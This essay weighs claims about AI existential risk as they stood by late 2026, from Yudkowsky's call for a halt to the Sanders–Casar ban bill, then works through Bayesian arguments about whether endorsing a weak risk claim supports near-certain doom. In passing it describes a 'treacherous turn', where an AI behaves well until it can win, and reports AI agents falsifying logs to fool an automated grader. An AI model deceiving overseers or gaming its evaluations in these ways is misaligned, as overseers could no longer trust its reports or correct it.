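In March 2023, a week after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that six months was far too short. He was nearly certain that superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth, so he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike.

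Later appeals still called for some form of halt but didn't claim that disaster was nearly certain. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, which gave no probability of disaster.

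In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Lichtenberg, they asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026) lists his three steps as outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Pacing is much less than a ban, since a company can slow down and still intend to build superintelligence.

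Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

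The summary's definition of superintelligence covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas Bostrom meant systems far beyond the best humans. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

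Like the earlier statements, the summary gives no probability, and the bill's supporters don't agree on one. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two supporters who work at AI companies. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Sanders cited Hinton, whose estimate is 10–20%, when he repeated his call for a ban in November.

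Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a long-running dispute about how to win such support. Moderates think cautious language keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messages and might act if someone stated the danger plainly. Both sides can cite the Sanders bill, because it would enact a ban much like the one MIRI wants, but its best-known sponsor argues for it using Hinton's estimate.

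The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. The Senate and House versions, introduced on 23 and 24 September, went to committee, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported in November that both were still there. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants it on the Democratic agenda "on day 1". President Trump could veto it, and his administration has moved in the opposite direction. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard. An order he signed in June created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes.

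### Why a 10% risk can justify a halt

Few people would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Axios used a similar comparison to explain why Hubinger's number alarmed people outside the AI companies. Researchers inside those companies often use such figures to express great uncertainty about a new technology. The comparison leaves out the benefits of AI, which a rough calculation can include.

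Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would end all death from disease, age and accident on the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so a one-year halt would lose about 60 million lives. But if the halt cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%, it would save 80 million of the eight billion people alive, on average. It would therefore save more lives than it lost, even without counting future generations.

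The calculation depends on how much the halt reduces the risk. If researchers made no progress on safety during that year, or if a less careful developer took the lead, the halt might achieve nothing or make things worse. Opponents of a pause often argue that the United States can't let China get to superintelligence first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, replied in Common Dreams that China is worried about existential risk too. People who put the risk at 10% and 2% could agree about a pause if they agreed that it would work, and two people who both put it at 10% could disagree because only one of them trusted China to take part.

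The exact probability of catastrophe matters more for how long a halt should last and how far governments should go to enforce it. If it is 10%, a permanent ban would give up a 90% chance that the technology causes no catastrophe and perhaps brings enormous benefits, so a ban that ends once the technology is safe makes more sense. An airstrike on a nuclear power's data centre could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. That risk is much easier to defend at 95% than at 10%, where it is hard to justify unless the strike would remove most of the danger.

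Yudkowsky's view of the alternatives also explains why he would accept odds that others find intolerable. He was willing to run a powerful AI with just under a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, as long as it stopped anyone from building a worse one. A system with Hubinger's 10% risk of extinction would be much safer than what he expects.

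## What changed between the strong claims and the accepted ones

By the end of 2026, institutions had changed every early claim they accepted. The table compares each claim's original form with its accepted form and gives the highest level of endorsement that governments, AI companies and researchers have given it. The levels, from lowest to highest, are naming the risk, warning of it, acting on it and calling the outcome likely. The table leaves out the public because the 100 million views of Jacob Coxon's resignation post don't measure agreement, and some readers presumably thought he was wrong.

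| Claim | Original form | Accepted form | Governments | AI companies | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | Catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of superintelligence (Bostrom, 2014) | Reducing the risk should be a global priority | Name it (September 2023) | Executives warn (May 2023) | Warn (May 2023) |
| Catastrophic risk | An AI could rearrange all the matter around it, people included (Yudkowsky, 2008) | One incident could kill or injure more than 50 people | Act (September 2025) | Act, by promising controls (September 2026) | Median expert calls a similar event likely by 2050 |
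| Loss of control | Almost any capable agent will seek power (Omohundro, 2008) | AI could outrun people's ability to oversee it | Act (September 2025) | Act, by promising controls (September 2026) | Warn (by February 2026) |
| Intelligence explosion | It will "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine (Good, 1965) | Automated AI research could fit years of progress into months | Name its cause, AI that builds better AI (by 2026) | Senior staff warn (September 2026) | Warn (September 2026) |
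| Decisive strategic advantage | The first project to reach superintelligence could dominate the world (Bostrom, 2014) | A rival state could gain a dangerous lead | Act on the weaker form (by November 2026) | Senior staff warn (September 2026) | Warn (September 2026) |
| Near-certain doom | Superintelligence built by present methods would almost certainly kill everyone (Yudkowsky, 2022) | None | None | None | A few individuals call it likely (since 2022) |

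Outside the last row, the top grade appears only once, for the claim about the smallest disaster. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expects AI to cause a disaster by 2050, but one that kills 50 people would count. The entries for companies are also generous. Three are based on executives or senior scientists who signed as individuals, and two on promises in the White House accord, which no court can enforce.

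### Common changes and exceptions

The most common change is from "will" to "could". Good and Omohundro wrote about what machines would do, whereas the September 2026 paper on automated research and the letter Burnham read out are about what might happen. Stronger language survives in academic journals. Bareis and colleagues reviewed a paper in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI "will lead to the permanent disempowerment" of humanity by 2100 at the latest, and they also found many attempts to calculate the probability of catastrophe. Someone writing a journal article only has to persuade an editor and a few reviewers that it is worth publishing, but everyone who signs a joint statement has to accept its wording.

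Probabilities no longer appear in joint texts, but they are still part of the debate. In 2025 Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60%, under certain conditions. A year later they and 20 others published a paper that gives no probability. Hubinger and Christiano have also given probabilities, but only as their own estimates.

People now expect the transition to superintelligence to take longer but begin sooner. Its expected length has grown from Yudkowsky's weeks or hours to many months. Good and Vinge both looked about three decades ahead, whereas Christiano was worried in 2026 about the next three years.

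Human misuse has also joined the runaway machine as a source of danger, and in the American state laws it comes first.

Some of these changes corrected the early claims, while others only made them easier to sign. People had good reasons to doubt that an AI could transform itself within hours, such as the months that training runs last. Leaving out a probability didn't correct anything, but it let people who put the risk at 2% and people who put it at 60% sign the same text.

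The idea of an intelligence explosion gained support late but quickly. Researchers were divided about it in 2023, and three years later some of the field's most senior scientists were asking governments to prepare for it.

The claim that a machine could gain a decisive strategic advantage became acceptable once people made it about a rival state instead. The claim that AI makes doom nearly certain has hardly changed in wording or support, although the halt to AI development its advocates want has become much more popular.

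### New arguments for an old conclusion

The reasons for worrying about AI also changed, and several people who shared the worry noticed this early. Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) describes Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* as locating the danger in the alignment problem, assuming a sudden jump in one system's abilities, and concluding that an existential catastrophe was likely.

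That argument depends heavily on the sudden jump, which puts one system far enough ahead to dominate the world and leaves people no time to solve alignment by trial and error. The jump also allows for what Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it can win. If abilities grow gradually, some weaker systems should try to deceive people and fail, which would warn developers. The July 2026 attack provided something like this warning, when investigators found OpenAI's agents experimenting with falsified logs, though mostly to fool an automated grader.

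Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the alignment problem but dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They argued that if people give AI systems a large role in the economy before solving alignment, human values will gradually lose their influence over the future. A reader who summarized Adamczewski's post pointed out that one AI would have to be far ahead of all other AIs to dominate the world, while a gradual loss of human influence only requires AIs to be far ahead of people.

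Others worried about dangers unrelated to alignment, such as misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski observed that these dangers would rarely be existential. He also thought the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI policy researcher, had already explained why he found the older scenario hard to believe. He gave his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. In the paperclip story, somebody acquires an extremely capable machine and then gives it a goal. In machine learning, developers usually give a system feedback from the start, and it becomes capable as they train it. The story also assumes that human wishes are too subtle to write down, but developers had already trained computers to recognise faces and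 fly helicopters, tasks that nobody can describe precisely either.

A good answer to the point about subtle wishes is that a machine might understand what people want and still not pursue it, but this changes the argument. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, called this the "target loading problem", meaning that even if developers knew exactly what they wanted an AI to do, they wouldn't know how to build one that tries to do it. Much of Yudkowsky's 2022 case for near-certain doom depends on this problem, so the reasoning behind the strongest claim has also changed, though its conclusion has not.

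Ngo came back from a conference on AI surprised by how much people's reasons for worry differed. He counted at least six arguments, and thought a person could believe any one without the others. Besides target loading, they included the older fear of a machine that maximizes the wrong thing, and the fear that competition would push companies to hand over control. Another was that no human could be trusted with absolute power, even if the AI was obedient. The broadest was that AI will change the world so much that it must be worth trying to influence the result.

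When people keep a conclusion but change their reasons for it, they may have wanted the conclusion all along. Garfinkel called this change of reasons "justification drift" and compared it to a car's "check engine light". When an audience member asked whether he had seen it happen, he said he had, including in himself. He had started out worried about existential accidents and now gave more weight to political instability.

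Ngo also thought changing reasons were a warning sign, but he offered a comparison with nuclear weapons that suggests otherwise. Before the first one was built, people could have worried that governments would use it deliberately, that it would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be far larger than expected, or that it would destabilize politics. They might have disagreed about all four and still been right to worry.

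In the comments on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, someone who took part in the early discussions objected that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had held several of the supposedly new views from the beginning. For example, early writers had wanted a single world power partly because they expected competition among several powers to end badly. Ngo replied that three explanations for the change could all be partly true. Newcomers may have brought their own reasons, early believers may have changed their minds, or the early writers may have emphasized only some of what they believed. He later concluded that several of his six arguments were really the same argument, that AI would make humans the second most intelligent species on Earth and so unlikely to keep control of their future.

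Newcomers probably explain much of the change since 2019. Most of the experts in Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence, and people who never relied on Bostrom's argument can't have moved away from it. The conclusion has also weakened, from a likely catastrophe to a possible one, which makes the change look less like a defence of a fixed belief. Garfinkel's warning is most relevant to people who have kept a high estimate of the risk through several changes of argument.

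New reasons for accepting the weak claim don't support the old reasons for it. Suppose two legislators vote for the same AI safety law. One has read Bostrom and fears a power-seeking machine. The other has heard a briefing on nerve agents and thinks Bostrom's theory is nonsense. Both votes count equally towards passing the law, but the second legislator would have voted the same way if Bostrom had been wrong about everything, so that vote can't be evidence that Bostrom was right.

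Some reasons support a weaker claim but count against a stronger one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems might want power, but not badly enough to destroy humanity for it. States seek power without wiping out all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. Anyone convinced by this would have reason to fear losing control to AI, but also to doubt that doom is nearly certain.

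### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

An AI catastrophe might not involve a superintelligence. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative catastrophe develops from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

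Her example of an accumulative catastrophe takes place in 2040. Faked images and recordings have made public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and homes are full of devices that criminals can hijack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets collapse and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

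A decisive catastrophe begins with a single system that can reach almost every part of society and that nothing can stop. In an accumulative catastrophe, many systems each damage a particular part of society, and the damage spreads because those parts depend on one another. This can happen without any AI seeking power or being more intelligent than people.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 turned a regional health crisis into a global emergency. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread everywhere, but it doesn't show the collapse would be permanent, and the world's economy did recover from the pandemic. Her argument is therefore more convincing about catastrophe than about extinction.

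The accumulative view makes existential risk easier to accept for people who mainly worry about surveillance, fraud or unemployment. Critics of the 2023 statement saw extinction as competing with these harms for attention, whereas Kasirzadeh thinks the harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. But someone who accepts the risk for this reason has come no closer to accepting Bostrom's argument, and may want different policies. Kasirzadeh suggests central controls like those on nuclear weapons for decisive risks, but for accumulative risks she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings.

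Because of their single-incident rule, the American state laws might cover the cyberattack in her example but not the years of damage that made it so destructive.

### What silence about a strong claim can mean

An official text or joint statement that leaves out a strong claim may do so for at least three reasons:

- The institution considered the claim and rejected it.
- It never considered the claim.
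- Some of its members believe the claim but left it out so that others would agree to the text.

People can be tempted to pick the explanation that suits their side. In 2023, Hendrycks and Manning each claimed that many people who had stayed silent agreed with him.

If a phrase appears in an early draft and later disappears, somebody must have considered the claim, but the drafts alone won't show whether the others thought it was false or just awkward. The organizers may explain why they removed it, but they have an interest in making agreement look deeper than it was. An anonymous survey of signers about the strong claim would be better evidence. Members' own statements are easier to find, but people with strong views are more likely to make them. Views also change, as Krueger's have since 2023, so a later statement may not reflect what someone believed when signing.

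The 2023 statement, for example, doesn't say that doom is nearly certain, and the evidence suggests that its organizers left this claim out to keep agreement. They must have known of it, since Yudkowsky had made it in Time magazine two months earlier. Hendrycks said he wanted to unite people who disagreed about the nature of the danger. A published list gives his own estimate of the chance of doom as more than 80%, and Yudkowsky and Soares signed the statement though they thought it far too weak.

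Most signers probably didn't believe that doom was nearly certain. Schneier didn't, Hinton's later estimate was far lower, and few of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed that year can have been close to certain of it. If the organizers had included the claim, most of the people they asked would probably have refused to sign.

California's SB 53 doesn't include the claim that doom is nearly certain either, but there is less evidence about why. We can't infer from the known change between drafts, a lower casualty threshold, whether legislators thought humanity would survive. Some people involved in the wider campaign did take extinction seriously. Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and groups worried about rogue AI supported SB 53.

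Most of the legislators who voted for SB 53 probably never considered the claim of near-certain doom, because they didn't need a view on it to decide whether companies should report accidents. Some of the law's supporters may have believed it and kept quiet. A more ordinary explanation for its absence from the law is that laws set requirements for companies, and a forecast of human extinction would not help a court enforce them. Interviews with the sponsors or a survey of the legislators might change this assessment.

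### Defending one claim and acting on another

Advocates who hold a strong claim can easily hide behind a weak one. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this manoeuvre after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The weak claim is the motte, a stone tower on a mound that is easy to defend but dark and damp. The strong claim is the bailey, the pleasant land around the tower, where people would rather live but which has little more than a ditch to protect it. The inhabitants retreat to the tower when attackers press hard and return to the land when the attackers give up.

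Shackel accused postmodernist philosophers of making exciting claims, retreating to dull ones under criticism, and repeating the exciting ones once the critics had gone.

An advocate could use the 2023 statement to defend the much stronger claim that doom is nearly certain. Suppose he tells an audience that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. When a sceptic objects, the advocate replies that Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other experts have called extinction risk a global priority. This is true, so the sceptic has little to say. The advocate then demands policies that would make sense only if doom were nearly certain, which the signatures didn't establish.

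However, different people usually hold the two claims. Yudkowsky states the strong claim openly and complains that the statement is too weak, so it would be hard to accuse him of retreating to it. Hinton and Hubinger worry about extinction without claiming that it is nearly certain. Another reader of Adamczewski thought that most people who worry about existential risks consider them unlikely but extremely important, though outsiders often assume they consider them likely. If one person says 95% and another says 10%, they disagree, and neither has to defend the other's number.

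The charge is fair when the same person defends only the weak claim under questioning and then relies on the strong one without further argument. An organization can do this too, if it lets its boldest members raise the alarm and sends its most cautious ones to answer critics. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release was a mild example, because its headline went further than the statement.

The policy someone advocates helps show which claim they are relying on. Sanders cites Hinton to support his ban, and Hinton's estimate is high enough to justify a temporary halt. But an advocate who cited the 2023 signatures to support bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre would be open to Shackel's charge.

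Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. It is easy to argue that nobody has shown doom to be nearly certain, but much harder to argue that the risk is too small to matter. A lobbyist who argues only that doom is not nearly certain, and then opposes every safety test, is acting as if he had also shown the risk to be negligible.

Shackel noted that people can build a doctrine of this kind by redefining a word. His example was the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who made startling statements about truth but defined truth as a set of procedures for producing statements. Shackel argued that Foucault's statements were true but mundane under that definition.

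Terms in the AI debate have also changed meaning, though not necessarily because anyone meant to mislead. The White House and six companies have signed an accord on superintelligence, but the administration applies that term to existing AI systems. Twenty-two experts have warned of an intelligence explosion, but they meant a much slower event than the one Yudkowsky predicted. Without these definitions, the two statements together sound like an official endorsement of Good and Bostrom.

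## Whether acceptance of the weak claim supports the strong one

An endorsement of the weak claim is usually some evidence for near-certain doom, but the support it adds is small and limited. In 2015 many prominent AI researchers dismissed Bostrom's views, and by the end of 2026 three American states had laws about catastrophic risk from AI. Someone who believes in near-certain doom could argue that experts and officials who were wrong to ignore the danger, and now admit it, may still be underestimating it. However, their endorsement of the weak claim can be evidence against near-certain doom if the institutions knew about the strong claim and declined to endorse it.

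### A worked example

Let W be the weak claim, that the risk is serious enough to be a priority, and let S be the strong claim, that doom is nearly certain. S implies W. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reader gives W a 40% chance and S a 4% chance before hearing what any institution thinks. Institutions sometimes miss real dangers and sometimes warn of false ones, so suppose also that they endorse W with a probability of 60% if it is true and 20% if it is false.

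It helps to picture 1,000 possible worlds in these proportions.

| | Worlds | Worlds where institutions endorse W |
|---|---|---|
| S is true, and so is W | 40 | 24 |
| W is true but S is false | 360 | 216 |
| Neither is true | 600 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 |

Once institutions endorse W, only the 360 worlds in the last column remain possible. W is true in 240 of them, so its probability rises from 40% to 67%. S is true in 24, so its probability rises from 4% to 6.7%.

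The example assumes that endorsement depends on S only through W. Once we know whether W is true, also learning whether S is true doesn't help us predict what institutions will do. Philosophers call this "screening off". Similarly, a smoke alarm responds only to smoke, so it is as likely to go off for burnt toast as for a house fire that makes the same amount of smoke. Hearing the alarm is still a reason to worry about a fire, but if only one smoky kitchen in ten is on fire, the alarm alone can't justify putting the chance of a fire above one in ten.

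Endorsements of W cannot raise S above 10%, because S has only a 10% chance of being true even if W is certain. A second endorsement, independent of the first and equally informative, would raise W to 86% and S to 8.6%. A third would raise them to 95% and 9.5%. Real endorsements add up more slowly than this because institutions copy each other. New York and Illinois took their definition of catastrophic risk from California, so the three laws are weaker evidence than three separate judgements would be.

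The gain depends heavily on how readily institutions endorse false warnings. If they would endorse W 40% of the time when it is false, because warnings make companies look powerful or require little of governments, then the probability of W rises only to 50% and that of S to 5%.

It also depends on what the reader believed at the start. Suppose a second reader gives W the same 40% but gives S 30%, because she thinks that most serious AI risk is the risk of everyone dying. The same endorsement raises her probability for S to 50%. This gives her good reason to be more worried, and she may feel that institutions have vindicated her. But the endorsement doesn't support her view that most serious AI risk is the risk of everyone dying, because S makes up three-quarters of her probability for W both before and after it.

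Evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well can't change the ratio between their probabilities, which the philosopher of science Karl Popper thought was "shattering". *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a version of Popper's example. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that swans are black everywhere except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are white. Someone who only looks at swans in Raleigh can count white ones forever without learning which hypothesis is better. Under screening off, endorsements of W likewise can't help anyone choose between near-certain doom and a serious but much smaller risk.

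A strong claim that doesn't imply W has a different ceiling. For example, an intelligence explosion might happen without any serious risk of catastrophe. If a reader gives it a 30% chance when W is true and a 10% chance when W is false, her overall estimate starts at 18%. Endorsement of W then raises that estimate to 23%, and greater confidence in W alone could never raise it above 30%.

### Popper and Miller on what evidence can support

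S consists of W and the conditional "if W then S". Logicians count that conditional as false only when W is true and S is false, so it holds in 640 of the original 1,000 worlds (64%) and, after the endorsement, in 144 of the remaining 360 (40%). The probability of W rose by about 27 percentage points and that of the conditional fell by 24, so the probability of S rose by less than three.

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, turned this pattern into an argument against the idea that evidence can ever make a theory more probable by induction, meaning reasoning that goes beyond what the evidence strictly implies. They split any hypothesis into two parts:

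1. "The hypothesis or the evidence is true." This follows from the evidence by logic alone.
2. "The hypothesis is true or the evidence is false." Popper and Miller held that this part contains everything in the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence.

The two parts together are equivalent to the hypothesis. Popper and Miller proved that, except in extreme cases, learning the evidence lowers the probability of the second part. They concluded that evidence supports only what it already implies and counts against the rest, a result they called "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of the calculus of probability".

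In the worked example, suppose the reader learns for certain that W is true and treats W as the evidence. Since S implies W, the first part, "S or W", is just W. The second part, "S or not W", means "if W then S", and its probability falls from 64% to 10%. The endorsement makes W more likely without proving it, so it lowers that probability only to 40%.

This argument proves too much to help a sceptic about doom, because it would apply equally to the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Most philosophers who have examined it think it fails. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, which surveys the objections, traces the main fault to the claim that the second part contains everything that goes beyond the evidence. Most of what a hypothesis implies follows only from both parts together. For example, S implies that if a company builds superintelligence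 by present methods, everyone will very probably die. This goes beyond W, but it doesn't follow from "if W then S", since that conditional would also be true if AI were harmless.

Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, accepted the split but denied that support for the first part is purely deductive. He compared two cases in which the statements have the same logical relations. In the first, the evidence raises a hypothesis from 50% to 60%, and in the second it lowers a hypothesis from 70% to 60%. The second part falls from 80% to 60% in both cases, so the difference must come from the first part, which rises from 70% to 100% in the first case and from 90% to 100% in the second. Eells argued that because logic alone cannot explain this difference, the gain must include some inductive support.

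I. J. Good, the statistician who had predicted the intelligence explosion, was also among the critics. Good (1990), in *A Suspicious Feature of the Popper/Miller Argument*, applied Popper and Miller's form of argument to evidence that undermines a hypothesis. It implied that even a refuted hypothesis has a part that the evidence supports, which he found absurd. Intellectual Mathematics disputes this objection, because someone who learns that space is not Euclidean has to give up Euclid's parallel postulate but can sensibly keep his other axioms.

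Popper and Miller replied to their critics that believers in induction should find a better way to describe what goes beyond the evidence. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't repair their proof.

The fall from 64% to 40% is calculated correctly, but it isn't evidence against S. The conditional started high mostly because it holds in all 600 worlds where W is false, and the endorsement ruled out 480 of those. The share of worlds with W true in which S is also true matters more. That share is one in ten both before and after the endorsement, so the endorsement adds no support for the step from a serious risk to near-certain doom.

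### A claim about the moon gains just as much

In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel examined the "converse consequence condition", which holds that evidence confirming a claim also confirms any stronger claim that implies it. This principle would make it much easier to argue for near-certain doom. Endorsement of the weak claim confirms that claim, and near-certain doom implies it, so endorsement would confirm near-certain doom too.

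Hempel saw that this condition causes trouble when combined with the plausible "special consequence condition", which says that evidence for a claim is also evidence for whatever follows from it. Rain in Oxford confirms the claim that it is raining in Oxford. The longer claim "it is raining in Oxford and the moon is made of cheese" implies the shorter one, so by the first condition the rain confirms the longer claim too. But the longer claim also implies that the moon is made of cheese, so by the second condition the rain confirms that as well. Anyone who accepts both conditions has to accept that any evidence confirms any claim. Hempel kept the special consequence condition and gave up the converse one.

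Probability avoids this disaster, but part of the oddity remains. Suppose the chance that the moon is made of cheese is one in a million, whatever is true about AI. Then "W and the moon is made of cheese" starts at 0.4 in a million, and the endorsement of W raises it to about 0.67 in a million, a gain of two-thirds, the same as for S. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence* (Hawthorne and Fitelson, 2004) describes it as an undesirable consequence of simple deductive theories of confirmation. Bayesian theories, which measure support by changes in probability, may seem to share it, according to the paper.

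One reply is that the problem is tolerable, because the evidence still doesn't confirm the irrelevant part of the combined claim on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) attributes this view to the philosopher Theo Kuipers. The endorsement leaves the chance that the moon is made of cheese at one in a million. Likewise, the combined claim of near-certain doom gains support only because it includes W, and the rest of the claim gains none.

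According to the encyclopedia article *Confirmation Theory*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a stricter definition, under which evidence confirms a claim only if it raises the probability of every component. The cheese moon claim would then not be confirmed, and neither would near-certain doom if screening off holds. But it is hard to decide what counts as a component. If any logical consequence counts, then so does Popper and Miller's second part, which nearly always becomes less probable, and hardly any evidence would confirm anything.

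How large the problem looks also depends on how one measures support. W, S and the cheese claim all gained two-thirds in proportional terms, but in percentage points W gained 27, S less than three and the cheese claim almost nothing. Percentage points seem closer to common sense, but they can mislead when the evidence is unfavourable. If institutions had declined to endorse W, its probability would have fallen from 40% to 25%, while the cheese claim would have lost almost nothing because its probability was already close to zero. Someone could therefore make a claim look robust against unfavourable evidence by adding nonsense to it. The philosophers Crupi and Tentori call this version of the problem "more troublesome", and think choosing the right measure may solve it.

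An advocate of near-certain doom who says that the endorsements "confirm" the claim could therefore be saying something true that sounds like a much stronger statement. *Confirmation and Relevance*, an essay on the logic of evidence, credits the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with noticing that "confirm" is ambiguous. It can mean that evidence has made a claim more probable than before, or that it has made the claim probable. In the worked example, the endorsement confirms W in both senses but S only in the first.

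### If institutions endorse one claim and decline the other

Screening off is a convenient assumption, but it may be false. Institutions might behave differently in a world where doom is nearly certain than in a world where AI is merely a serious danger. The effect on S follows from a simple rule:

**new probability of S = old probability of S × (chance of the endorsement if S is true ÷ overall chance of the endorsement)**

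So the endorsement raises the probability of S only if it is more likely when S is true than it is on average. The table applies this rule to three illustrative cases.

| Case | Chance of endorsement if S is true | If W is true without S | If neither is true | W afterwards | S afterwards | S as a share of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening off | 60% | 60% | 20% | 67% | 6.7% | 10% |
| Institutions endorse W and decline S | 30% | 60% | 20% | 66% | 3.4% | 5% |
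| S would make its dangers easier to see | 90% | 60% | 20% | 68% | 9.7% | 14% |

Suppose institutions considered the strong claim, that doom is nearly certain, but rejected it and endorsed only the weak claim. Their endorsement would make the weak claim much more probable and the strong claim slightly less probable. If the strong claim were true, some of these institutions would probably have found the case for it persuasive and said so.

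The third case suits the believer better. If doom were nearly certain, researchers might keep finding alarming behaviour and failing to correct it, and institutions would be more likely to endorse at least the weak claim. The probability of S more than doubles. The 10% ceiling also disappears, and a second, independent endorsement of the same kind would raise S to 17%. The probability of "If W then S" still falls, from 64% to 42%, even though the endorsement now favours S over a milder risk. This is another reason not to treat a fall in that conditional as a sign that the evidence does not support S.

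With the other numbers unchanged, the endorsement leaves the probability of S the same if the chance of endorsement given S is 35%. If that chance is between 35% and 60%, the endorsement makes S more likely but raises the probability of the milder version of W by a larger proportion. At 45%, for example, the probability of S rises to about 5%, but its share of W's probability falls from 10% to about 8%.

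Which case applies depends on whose endorsement it is. California's legislators and the organizers of the 2023 statement had other reasons to leave S out of their texts, so its absence is weak evidence, and screening off is a reasonable approximation for both groups. The second case fits AI researchers better, because survey teams have asked them directly about extinction, and few can have been close to certain of it. Their answers are much better evidence about S than its omission from any official text, though researchers may be wrong about systems nobody has built.

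Yudkowsky's own argument makes the third case hard to rely on. If the worst flaws stay hidden until the first critical try, a world heading for doom could look much like one with a modest risk until the last moment, and institutions would behave much the same in both. That protects his claim from the objection that most experts reject it, but he also can't count their partial agreement as evidence for anything beyond W. An advocate who says the danger is already visible has more trouble explaining why so many people who have looked at the evidence stop at the weak claim.

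The rule also implies that if a reader was almost sure that institutions would endorse W, their endorsement can't raise her probability for W much. Suppose she expected it with a probability of 95% if W was true and 85% if it was false, perhaps because she thought that politicians always warn about new technology in the end. Her probability then rises only from 40% to 43% for W, and from 4% to 4.3% for S. Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that people should take foreseeable news into account before it arrives. He lists experts signing letters and quitting their jobs among the things that can reasonably make someone more worried, but only if they are unexpected. He adds that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for a claim will later double. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 4% today and fully expects to put it at 20% after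 a few more open letters should revise one of those numbers now.

People who count the endorsements as evidence for doom should also have counted the earlier silence as evidence against it. In the worked example, an endorsement of W raises the probability of S from 4% to 6.7%, and a refusal lowers it to 2.5%. An endorsement has a 36% chance and a refusal 64%, so the two results average out to 4%. Hardly any governments or AI companies had endorsed the weak claim before 2023, and a believer who ignored their silence then can't give their endorsements full weight now.

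### Whether early warnings earn trust

Believers in the strong claim can also point to the track record of the people who made it. Yudkowsky worried about AI for two decades while most experts paid no attention. If he was right about the risk when they were wrong, perhaps people should also trust his prediction of doom.

This argument doesn't depend on institutions having an opinion about S, so it can avoid the screening-off problem. But it assumes that W is true, which institutional acceptance doesn't prove. It would also be double counting to raise the probability of S once because institutions endorsed W and again in full because that endorsement made Yudkowsky look reliable.

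Suppose, to be generous, that he was right about W. A reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that his method of reasoning about AI is reliable. She thinks S is 7% likely if it is and 1% likely if it isn't, which gives 4% overall. If a reliable method was twice as likely as an unreliable one to get W right, his success raises the chance that the method is reliable to 67%. Her estimate of S then rises from 4% to 5%, and it would reach only 7% if she trusted the method completely.

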